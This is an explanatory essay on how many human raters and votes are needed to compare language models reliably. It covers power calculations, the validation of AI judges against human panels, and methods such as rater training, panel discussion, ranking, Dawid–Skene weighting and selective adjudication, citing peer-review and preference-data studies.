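Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item, but their DICES simulation can't separate the effect of more ratings per item from that of a larger pool. The same people rate every item, so 100 ratings per item also means a pool of 100 people. Having 1,000 people each rate a few different items might do better than having one person or 100 people rate everything, but the simulation doesn't include that design.

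The exact budgets are also unreliable. For majority accuracy on DICES, *Forest vs Tree* found 1,000 ratings sufficient, with one per item. The follow-up needed 5,000, with 40 per item, even when each conversation had new raters. Both used a nominal distortion of 0.3 but applied it to model B in different ways. Each toxicity comment also has only about five real ratings, so a simulated panel of 40 mostly repeats the same few people's ratings.

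### Telling 53% from 50%

For a head-to-head comparison, a developer can calculate the sample size without a simulator. Suppose A would win a share $p$ of votes in the long run, and every vote comes from a different person on a different prompt. To have an 80% chance of a significant result in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the developer needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

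| True win rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | about 19,600 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 53% | about 2,200 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |

Halving a model's lead over 50% roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to detect it. If the true win rate is 53%, about 1,070 votes give a margin of error of 3 points, but a study of that size would still miss the difference half the time. Ties increase the number of comparisons needed because they don't favour either model. If 26% of votes are ties, as in MultiPref, getting 2,200 decisive votes takes about 3,000 comparisons.

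Suppose five people supply all 2,200 votes, or 440 each. How often people prefer A varies with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so about two thirds of people would choose A on 48% to 58% of prompts. These differences make up only 1% of the variance in votes, but they raise the standard error from 1.1 points to 2.5 because the result depends on which five people took part. A proper confidence interval, which treats A's win rate with each person as one observation, runs from about 46% to 60%.

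If the developer ignores this and treats the votes as independent, the usual test will show a significant difference about 40% of the time even when users as a whole are evenly split between the models. Collecting more votes from the same five people raises that rate, because the calculated margin of error keeps shrinking while the real one hardly changes.

The number of people needed to detect a 53% win rate depends on how many votes each one gives:

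| Votes per person | People needed | Total votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2,200 | 2,200 |
| 20 | about 130 | 2,600 |
| 100 | about 44 | 4,400 |
| Unlimited | at least 22 | – |

Twenty votes per rater is a reasonable compromise. It requires about a fifth more votes than recruiting a new person for every comparison, but far fewer people.

Reusing prompts has a similar effect. If 2,200 different people vote but there are only 100 prompts, the standard error is about 2.2 points, assuming the item variance from the earlier example. The comparison would be a more reliable guide to which model is better on those 100 prompts than to which is better in general.

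### The panels that researchers use

Published evaluations often fall far short of these numbers. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined human evaluations of long generated texts in computational linguistics papers. Among papers that reported the number of raters, the median was three. Three was also the most common number, used in 32% of papers, followed by two, in 20%. Another 23% of all papers didn't report how many raters they used, and 15% didn't report how many samples the raters judged.

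With three raters who differ as much as those in the example above, the standard error of a win rate is at least 2.9 points, no matter how many responses they judge. A small panel can still detect a large difference, such as a 70% win rate, if the raters' tastes are not too unusual, but it can't establish that one model is slightly better than another.

Only about half the papers with more than one rater reported agreement. Those that did calculated it from a median of 190 samples, so their figures are rough. At 73% agreement on 190 two-way choices, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, or 0.13 in kappa.

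### Checking an AI judge against a few people

Many researchers now use an AI model for most of the judging and check it against a small human panel. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 21 of 49 studies validated their AI judge with one to four human experts, and 13 used none. Only five studies used 20 or more, including HealthBench, which used 262 physicians. Outside medicine, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 AI judges on 1,994 samples but used three experts per sample.

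Comparing an AI judge with the average of several human raters can make the judge look better than it is. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), five people, four of whom wrote the paper, rated 198 responses, with three ratings per response. The AI judge agreed with the human average more than the humans agreed with one another. The paper explains that this is probably because averaging removes some individual noise. If three human raters correlate at 0.30 with one another, a fourth of the same quality would correlate at 0.41 with their average, so an AI judge that reached 0.41 would be no better than one more person.

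For *RobustMAD* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants that detect anomalies, five experts checked an AI judge's scores on 370 questions. They saw each score and the judge's explanation, then marked whether they agreed. The researchers considered blind scoring but chose this method because it was less tiring. They used experts who hadn't helped write the questions, to reduce bias from earlier work, but the displayed scores could still influence the experts. An expert who would have given a 3 may accept a 4 with a plausible explanation, so the result is likely to overstate how well the judge matches experts who score independently.

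A better method is to test whether the AI judge could take a human rater's place. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) introduced a statistical test for this, but the test requires the same people to rate every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. It draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the judge's rating and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if we can be 95% confident that disagreement (one minus alpha) rises by less than 10%.

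Omar and colleagues tested 18 AI models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%, and in 47% when each used its best prompting method. On MultiPref, where human alpha was 0.28, the strongest judge raised it to 0.33 and the weakest lowered it to 0.12. On DICES, ten of the 11 judges lowered alpha from 0.20 to between 0.06 and 0.16. A developer therefore can't assume a judge that works for one task will work for another.

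About 100 items are often enough for the test, but the test is uninformative when the human raters hardly agree. In simulations, an AI that answered at random began to pass once the raters' alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, and most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs were below that.

Passing also doesn't show that the judge will pick the right model. Suppose an AI judge and a human disagree on 30% of comparisons. With 200 items, the difference between the AI's win rate for model A and the human's has a margin of error of nearly 8 percentage points. The judge could favour A by 5 points without anyone noticing. Reliably detecting a 3-point bias would take about 2,600 items with human votes, more than the 2,200 votes needed to detect a 53% win rate directly. Validation on this scale is worthwhile only if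 the developer reuses the judge for many comparisons, and the judge's bias may change when the models change.

High agreement can also hide a judge's failure to find rare problems. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested AI models as validators of BLiMP, a benchmark that pairs acceptable English sentences with unacceptable ones. The AI validators agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But only about one pair in 20 had a problem, so a validator that never flagged anything would have scored about 95%. The AI validators found 9% to 20% of the problem pairs, while one person found 47%. On a measure that combines problems found with false alarms, the best validator matched one human judge but not three.

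More AI judges don't make up for this, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli found that nine AI judges were worth about two independent ones. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges on three language tasks were also worth only about two independent ones. The 32 judges reproduced the spread of human answers as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people, depending on the task. By extrapolation, an unlimited number of similar judges would match at most 4.0 people.

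*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes using an AI judge to supplement human ratings. The AI rates every response, people rate a random sample of them, and the analysis uses the human ratings to correct the AI's errors. The method calculates how many human ratings a comparison needs to have a chosen chance of detecting a difference, and assigns more of them to the kinds of response for which the AI predicts human ratings poorly.

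## Getting more reliability without more raters

Adding raters raises the cost of every item, so funders and developers have also tried to get better judgments from panels of the same size. Most of their methods can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate, so agreement alone can't show whether a method worked.

### Clearer criteria and training

Training should help if raters disagree because they read the scale differently. *Grant Peer Review* (Sattler, McKnight and colleagues, 2015) tested this on 75 public health professors. A randomly chosen group watched an 11-minute video about the NIH's nine-point scale, and their single-rater reliability was 0.89, compared with 0.61 for the others. But the professors only matched four descriptions from the NIH's scoring guide, such as a strong proposal with numerous minor weaknesses, to the right numbers, and didn't read any proposals.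 The trained group got 74% right and the others 35%. Even experienced reviewers apparently don't know the scale well, but two people who know it perfectly can still disagree about whether a weakness is minor.

Trials with real reviews have been less encouraging. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) covers ten trials and concludes that training may bring little or no improvement. In one, trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of 9 errors, while untrained reviewers found 2.7. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues, 2021) tested feedback with 42 reviewers at the Foundation Dam. Some received reports on how their scores compared with the whole committee's, and the others received only general information. The individual reports did not bring scores closer together, and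 the reviewers who received them agreed less often about which proposals were eligible.

This kind of feedback corrects reviewers' general habits, but those habits may not matter much. In the larger Norwegian dataset, Hesselberg and colleagues traced only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement to stable differences between reviewers. Most of the variation came from particular applications or from how one reviewer read one application. They expect clearer criteria and structured forms to help more, though the gains would still be small.

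*Structured peer review* (Malički and Mehmani, 2024) reports a pilot at 23 Elsevier journals of a review form with nine set questions. Two reviewers made the same recommendation for 41% of 107 manuscripts, compared with 31% at the same journals in 2019–2021. The journals did not assign the form at random, so other changes since then may explain the increase.

There seems to be no comparable trial of training for preference raters. The closest evidence is that the *Safe RLHF* crowdworkers agreed more when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. When Yeh and colleagues examined why their three raters disagreed about items from Anthropic's dataset, they attributed 37% of the cases to different thresholds for a good enough response, 29% to different criteria, and only 2% to mistakes. Better instructions could address the first two causes. However, they had deliberately left "better" undefined,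 so these causes are probably less common under ordinary instructions.

Instructions can also raise agreement by replacing the raters' tastes with the developer's. Suppose two responses differ only in length and people are evenly divided about which they prefer, so two raters agree half the time. If the instructions favour the shorter response and each rater follows them 95% of the time, agreement rises to about 90% and kappa from 0 to 0.81, but the developer learns nothing new about users. This is fine if the raters are standing in for the developer. If the labels are meant to represent users, the developer should compare them with the choices of people who haven't seen the instructions.

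### Discussion

Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, held four mock NIH meetings with 42 experienced reviewers and a shared set of 25 cancer research applications. In each panel, three reviewers scored an application independently. The panel then discussed roughly the best-scoring half of the applications and scored them again. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha at each stage.

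| | Before discussion, all applications | Before discussion, only those later discussed | Three reviewers' final scores | Whole panel's final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement within panels | 0.090 | −0.224 | 0.553 | 0.665 |
| Agreement between panels | 0.231 | −0.012 | 0.095 | −0.052 |

Discussion made each panel look much more consistent, but it didn't bring the panels closer to one another. For the applications that were discussed, agreement between panels was about zero both before and after discussion. Pier and colleagues emphasize a fall from 0.231 to −0.052, but most of that fall occurs because the first figure also includes the weaker applications that no panel discussed.

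Part of the rise within panels came from a meeting rule. The three reviewers announced their final scores, and the other members were expected to score within the range of those scores or say openly that they had gone outside it.

There is some evidence that the panels moved apart. In the 12 cases where at least two panels discussed the same application, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points. If every panel had adopted one member's opinion, the gap would have grown by a factor of about 1.7, because a single opinion varies $\sqrt{3}$ times as much as the average of three. The actual factor was 1.8. But a panel discussed an application only if its own early scores were good, which kept those scores close together, so the gap was likely to widen somewhat anyway.

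Reviewers on a panel can change their scores together. In one panel, three reviewers announced a final score of 4 for the same application, on a scale where 1 is best. After the chair remarked that the concerns they had raised were serious, all three changed their scores to 5. Another panel gave that application a 3. Scores changed more often in panels whose members challenged one another more often, but four panels are too few to establish a pattern.

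Other studies also suggest that discussion has little effect on reliability. Pier and colleagues cite a Finnish experiment in which two randomly formed panels reviewed the same 65 applications and discussion did not make the reviews more reliable. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line.

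Who speaks first may not affect what a group decides. In *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment on 1,544 borderline papers at ICML, a machine learning conference. They asked either the most positive or the most negative reviewer to open the discussion, and found no evidence that the choice affected the decision. Those discussions were in writing and reviewers couldn't see one another's names, so the result may not apply to a meeting with a chair.

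Discussion is most useful when one rater knows something the others missed. Someone who points out that Spain won in Berlin on 14 July can correct the whole panel, but a preference between two poems can't be corrected this way. Australia's research council planned a compromise for its 2026 Investigator Grants, in which reviewers would score alone, then see one another's scores and comments, and could revise their own scores if they found an oversight (NHMRC, 2025). A developer who copies this should keep the original votes and calculate reliability from them.

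### Ranking instead of scoring

Like pairwise comparison, ranking cancels out differences in reviewers' strictness, because each reviewer compares applications only with others they have read. *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* (Tamblyn, Girard and colleagues, 2023) compared ranking with rating on 3,156 applications to a Canadian health research programme. Reviewers graded each application, then ranked their own set, breaking any ties.

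In the first phase, reviewers judged the applicants' records, and single-reviewer reliability was 0.54 for grades and 0.59 for ranks. In the second phase, reviewers judged the research plans of the applicants who got through, and single-reviewer reliability was 0.25 for grades and 0.38 for ranks. By the Spearman–Brown formula, five reviewers who ranked research plans were as reliable as about nine who graded them.

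Tamblyn and colleagues think breaking ties explains much of the second gain. Reviewers had given tied grades to 28% of their applications, and ranking made them look for smaller differences. But the study did not compare the ranks with grades adjusted for each reviewer's strictness. That adjustment might have produced some of the same gain with no extra work for reviewers.

A rank also depends on what else the reviewer read. Reviewers in the second phase had about ten applications each, so a good application could rank low in a strong set. Ranks can't show that a whole set is poor. AIBS's *Score, then Rank* (2023) describes a proposal by Erosheva and three other researchers to collect both scores and ranks.

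For model responses, the equivalent change is to have raters compare responses instead of scoring each one separately, which most preference datasets already do. Chang and colleagues cite earlier language research in which comparisons gave more reliable labels than rating scales. The gains in the two direct tests described earlier were much smaller than this research suggests, and in one test there was almost no gain.

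A rater can also rank many responses at once, as OpenAI's raters did for InstructGPT. Ranking nine responses produces 36 comparisons, but 19 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find the whole order. The 36 comparisons therefore contain much less information than 36 independent votes, and they all reflect one person's taste. Comparisons also don't show when every response is bad. When Yeh and colleagues let raters answer "both are bad", raters often chose that answer on the part of Anthropic's dataset about harmful requests, where the original format had forced a choice.

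### Weighting raters by estimated accuracy

A developer can give more weight to better raters even without an answer key. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. It estimates the correct answers and the raters' accuracy together, using each to improve the other.

Suppose three raters each compare the same 100 pairs. They all agree on 60. Rater 3 disagrees with the other two on 25, Rater 2 on 10 and Rater 1 on 5.

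1. Treat the majority's choice as correct. Rater 1 is then right 95% of the time, Rater 2 90% and Rater 3 75%.
2. Weight each vote by $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, where $p$ is the rater's estimated accuracy. The weights are 2.9, 2.2 and 1.1.
3. Use the weighted votes to work out how probable each answer is on each item.
4. Estimate each rater's accuracy again from those probabilities, and repeat from step 2 until the numbers stop changing.

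The estimates settle at 98%, 86% and 71%. With three raters and two equally common answers, the result also follows directly from the kappas between them:

$$(2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{\kappa_{12}\,\kappa_{13}}{\kappa_{23}} = \frac{0.70 \times 0.40}{0.30} \approx 0.93$$

which gives a $p_1$ of 0.98. Rater 1's final weight is 4.1, more than the other two raters' 1.8 and 0.9 combined. On the five items where Rater 1 stands alone, the method therefore overrules the majority. The full version estimates separate error rates for each correct answer, which helps when a rater calls too many responses harmful, for example.

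All of this assumes the raters' errors are independent. Suppose two of the three raters choose by length, like the raters in the earlier example who agreed on 82% of items but were right on only 58%. The third reads carefully and is right 84% of the time. The method would estimate that the two careless raters are right 90% of the time and the careful one 57%. It would then choose the careless pair's answer whenever they agreed.

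The method also treats an unusual preference as inaccuracy. Suppose 20% of raters prefer short answers, 80% prefer long ones, and everyone is consistent. If length decides 30% of the items and everyone agrees on the rest, the method would estimate the minority's accuracy at about 70%, the same as for someone who answers 30% of items wrongly by accident.

With a majority vote, panels of three would choose the short answer on about 10% of the items where length decides the preference. If votes are weighted by agreement, one rater from the majority, at an estimated 99% accuracy, outvotes two raters from the minority that prefers short answers, at 70%. The short answer wins only when all three raters prefer short answers, which happens on 0.8% of those items. Weighting by agreement therefore removes almost all of the minority's influence, even though a filter for inconsistent raters would keep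 them in.

It is safer to estimate raters' accuracy only on questions with known answers, such as who won Euro 2024, and to weight their votes only on questions of that kind. Votes on matters of taste can still count equally.

### A third rater only for disputed items

When two raters agree, a third can't change the majority, so a developer can hire the third only for items on which the first two disagree. At 73% agreement, this takes 2 + 0.27 = 2.27 labels per item instead of 3. For 40,000 items, it saves 29,200 labels and gives the same final labels as using three raters on every item.

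The saving also makes repeat labels more competitive for training. Three labels per item were cheaper than one only when a new item cost more than about 2.3 times as much as a label. Using a third rater only for disputed items lowers that threshold to about 1.1 times. Single labels are still better when new items are almost free.

However, the final labels are not equally reliable. If each rater is right 84% of the time and errors are independent, about 3.5% of the undisputed labels are wrong, compared with 16% of the disputed ones. On a disputed item, the first two votes cancel out, so the third rater alone decides the label. If people are evenly split on those items, the developer is paying for a third vote that is effectively random.

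The rule also distorts agreement figures. Counting every pair of votes in the finished dataset gives 65% agreement instead of 73%, because only disputed items have three votes. Calculating agreement from the first two votes alone avoids this distortion.

Shared errors are a bigger problem, because an item doesn't go to a third person when both raters make the same mistake. If both raters chose by length, only 18% of items would go to a third person, and about 40% of the labels on the other items would be wrong. Sending a random sample of undisputed items to a careful outside rater would reveal these errors.

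Another rule is to keep adding raters until one response leads by two votes. With the same independent raters, this takes 2.7 labels per item on average and gets 96% of items right, nearly as many as a fixed panel of five. The rule needs a limit on labels per item, since an item that divides raters evenly can take many labels and still end in an arbitrary verdict.

### AI raters on a human panel

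Filling the empty places on a panel with AI raters costs very little, but several AI raters add little more than one, as the studies of nine and 32 AI judges showed.

Choosing different models as judges doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The researchers had predicted that judges from the same model family, or with the same style of prompt, would share more errors. Neither factor explained the overlap, although model family made some difference on UltraFeedback.

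People seem to make different mistakes from AI models. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested how well people and four AI models could tell real images from synthetic ones that might appear as legal evidence. Across 999 images, the correlation in which images were judged correctly was 0.66 to 0.84 between AI models, but only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. At a correlation of 0.30, one person and one AI are worth about 1.5 independent raters, while two AI models with a correlation of 0.75 are worth about 1.1. Spotting fake images is quite different from comparing answers, so these figures may not carry over to preference data.

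AI raters that always vote together can add nothing to the accuracy of a majority vote. Suppose three people are each right 84% of the time, and their majority is right 93% of the time. If two AI raters join them that are also right 84% of the time but always give the same answer as each other, the majority of five is still right 93% of the time.

A single AI vote could replace the third person on disputed items, so each item would need only two human labels. But if the two people agree on 73% of items, one AI model would determine the labels for the other 27%, including most of the close calls. *JABER* (2026) cites evidence that response length, presentation order and a preference for their own output can influence AI judges. A reward model trained on these labels could learn the same preferences.

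AI raters may be more useful as assistants than as voters. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a 2025 project to build reward models, tested several labeling methods against its own human reference labels. AI labeling under human guidance matched the reference on 87% of objective items and 77% of subjective ones. Adding retrieved examples raised these rates to 93% and 84%. People without AI help did worse than AI with human guidance, especially on objective items, where an AI with suitable tools can check facts.

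An AI can also remove doubtful items. Chang and colleagues built pairs of agent records, each with an intended winner, and a majority of three raters chose that winner 73% of the time. Agreement rose to 84.2% after an AI judge removed the pairs where it disagreed with the intended winner. Adding a second judge raised it only to 84.6%, and the two judges together removed 31% of the pairs. The raters' confidence was about the same for the remaining pairs, so the filter probably didn't just keep the easiest ones.

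Using an AI's confidence to decide which items people should check is riskier. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained classifiers to detect hate speech on TikTok. The classifiers were more than 90% confident in 2% to 14% of their errors when people had labeled the training data, and in 11% to 39% when AI models had. A developer who sent only uncertain cases to people would therefore miss more of the errors made by a classifier trained on AI labels. But with three of the four base models, a classifier trained on 25,000 AI labels that cost $29 beat one trained on $316 worth of human labels.

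People who see the AI's answer first may just accept it, as the *RobustMAD* experts may have done. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from text, annotators made their own judgments before seeing the AI's. The AI still caught some things they had missed, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian.
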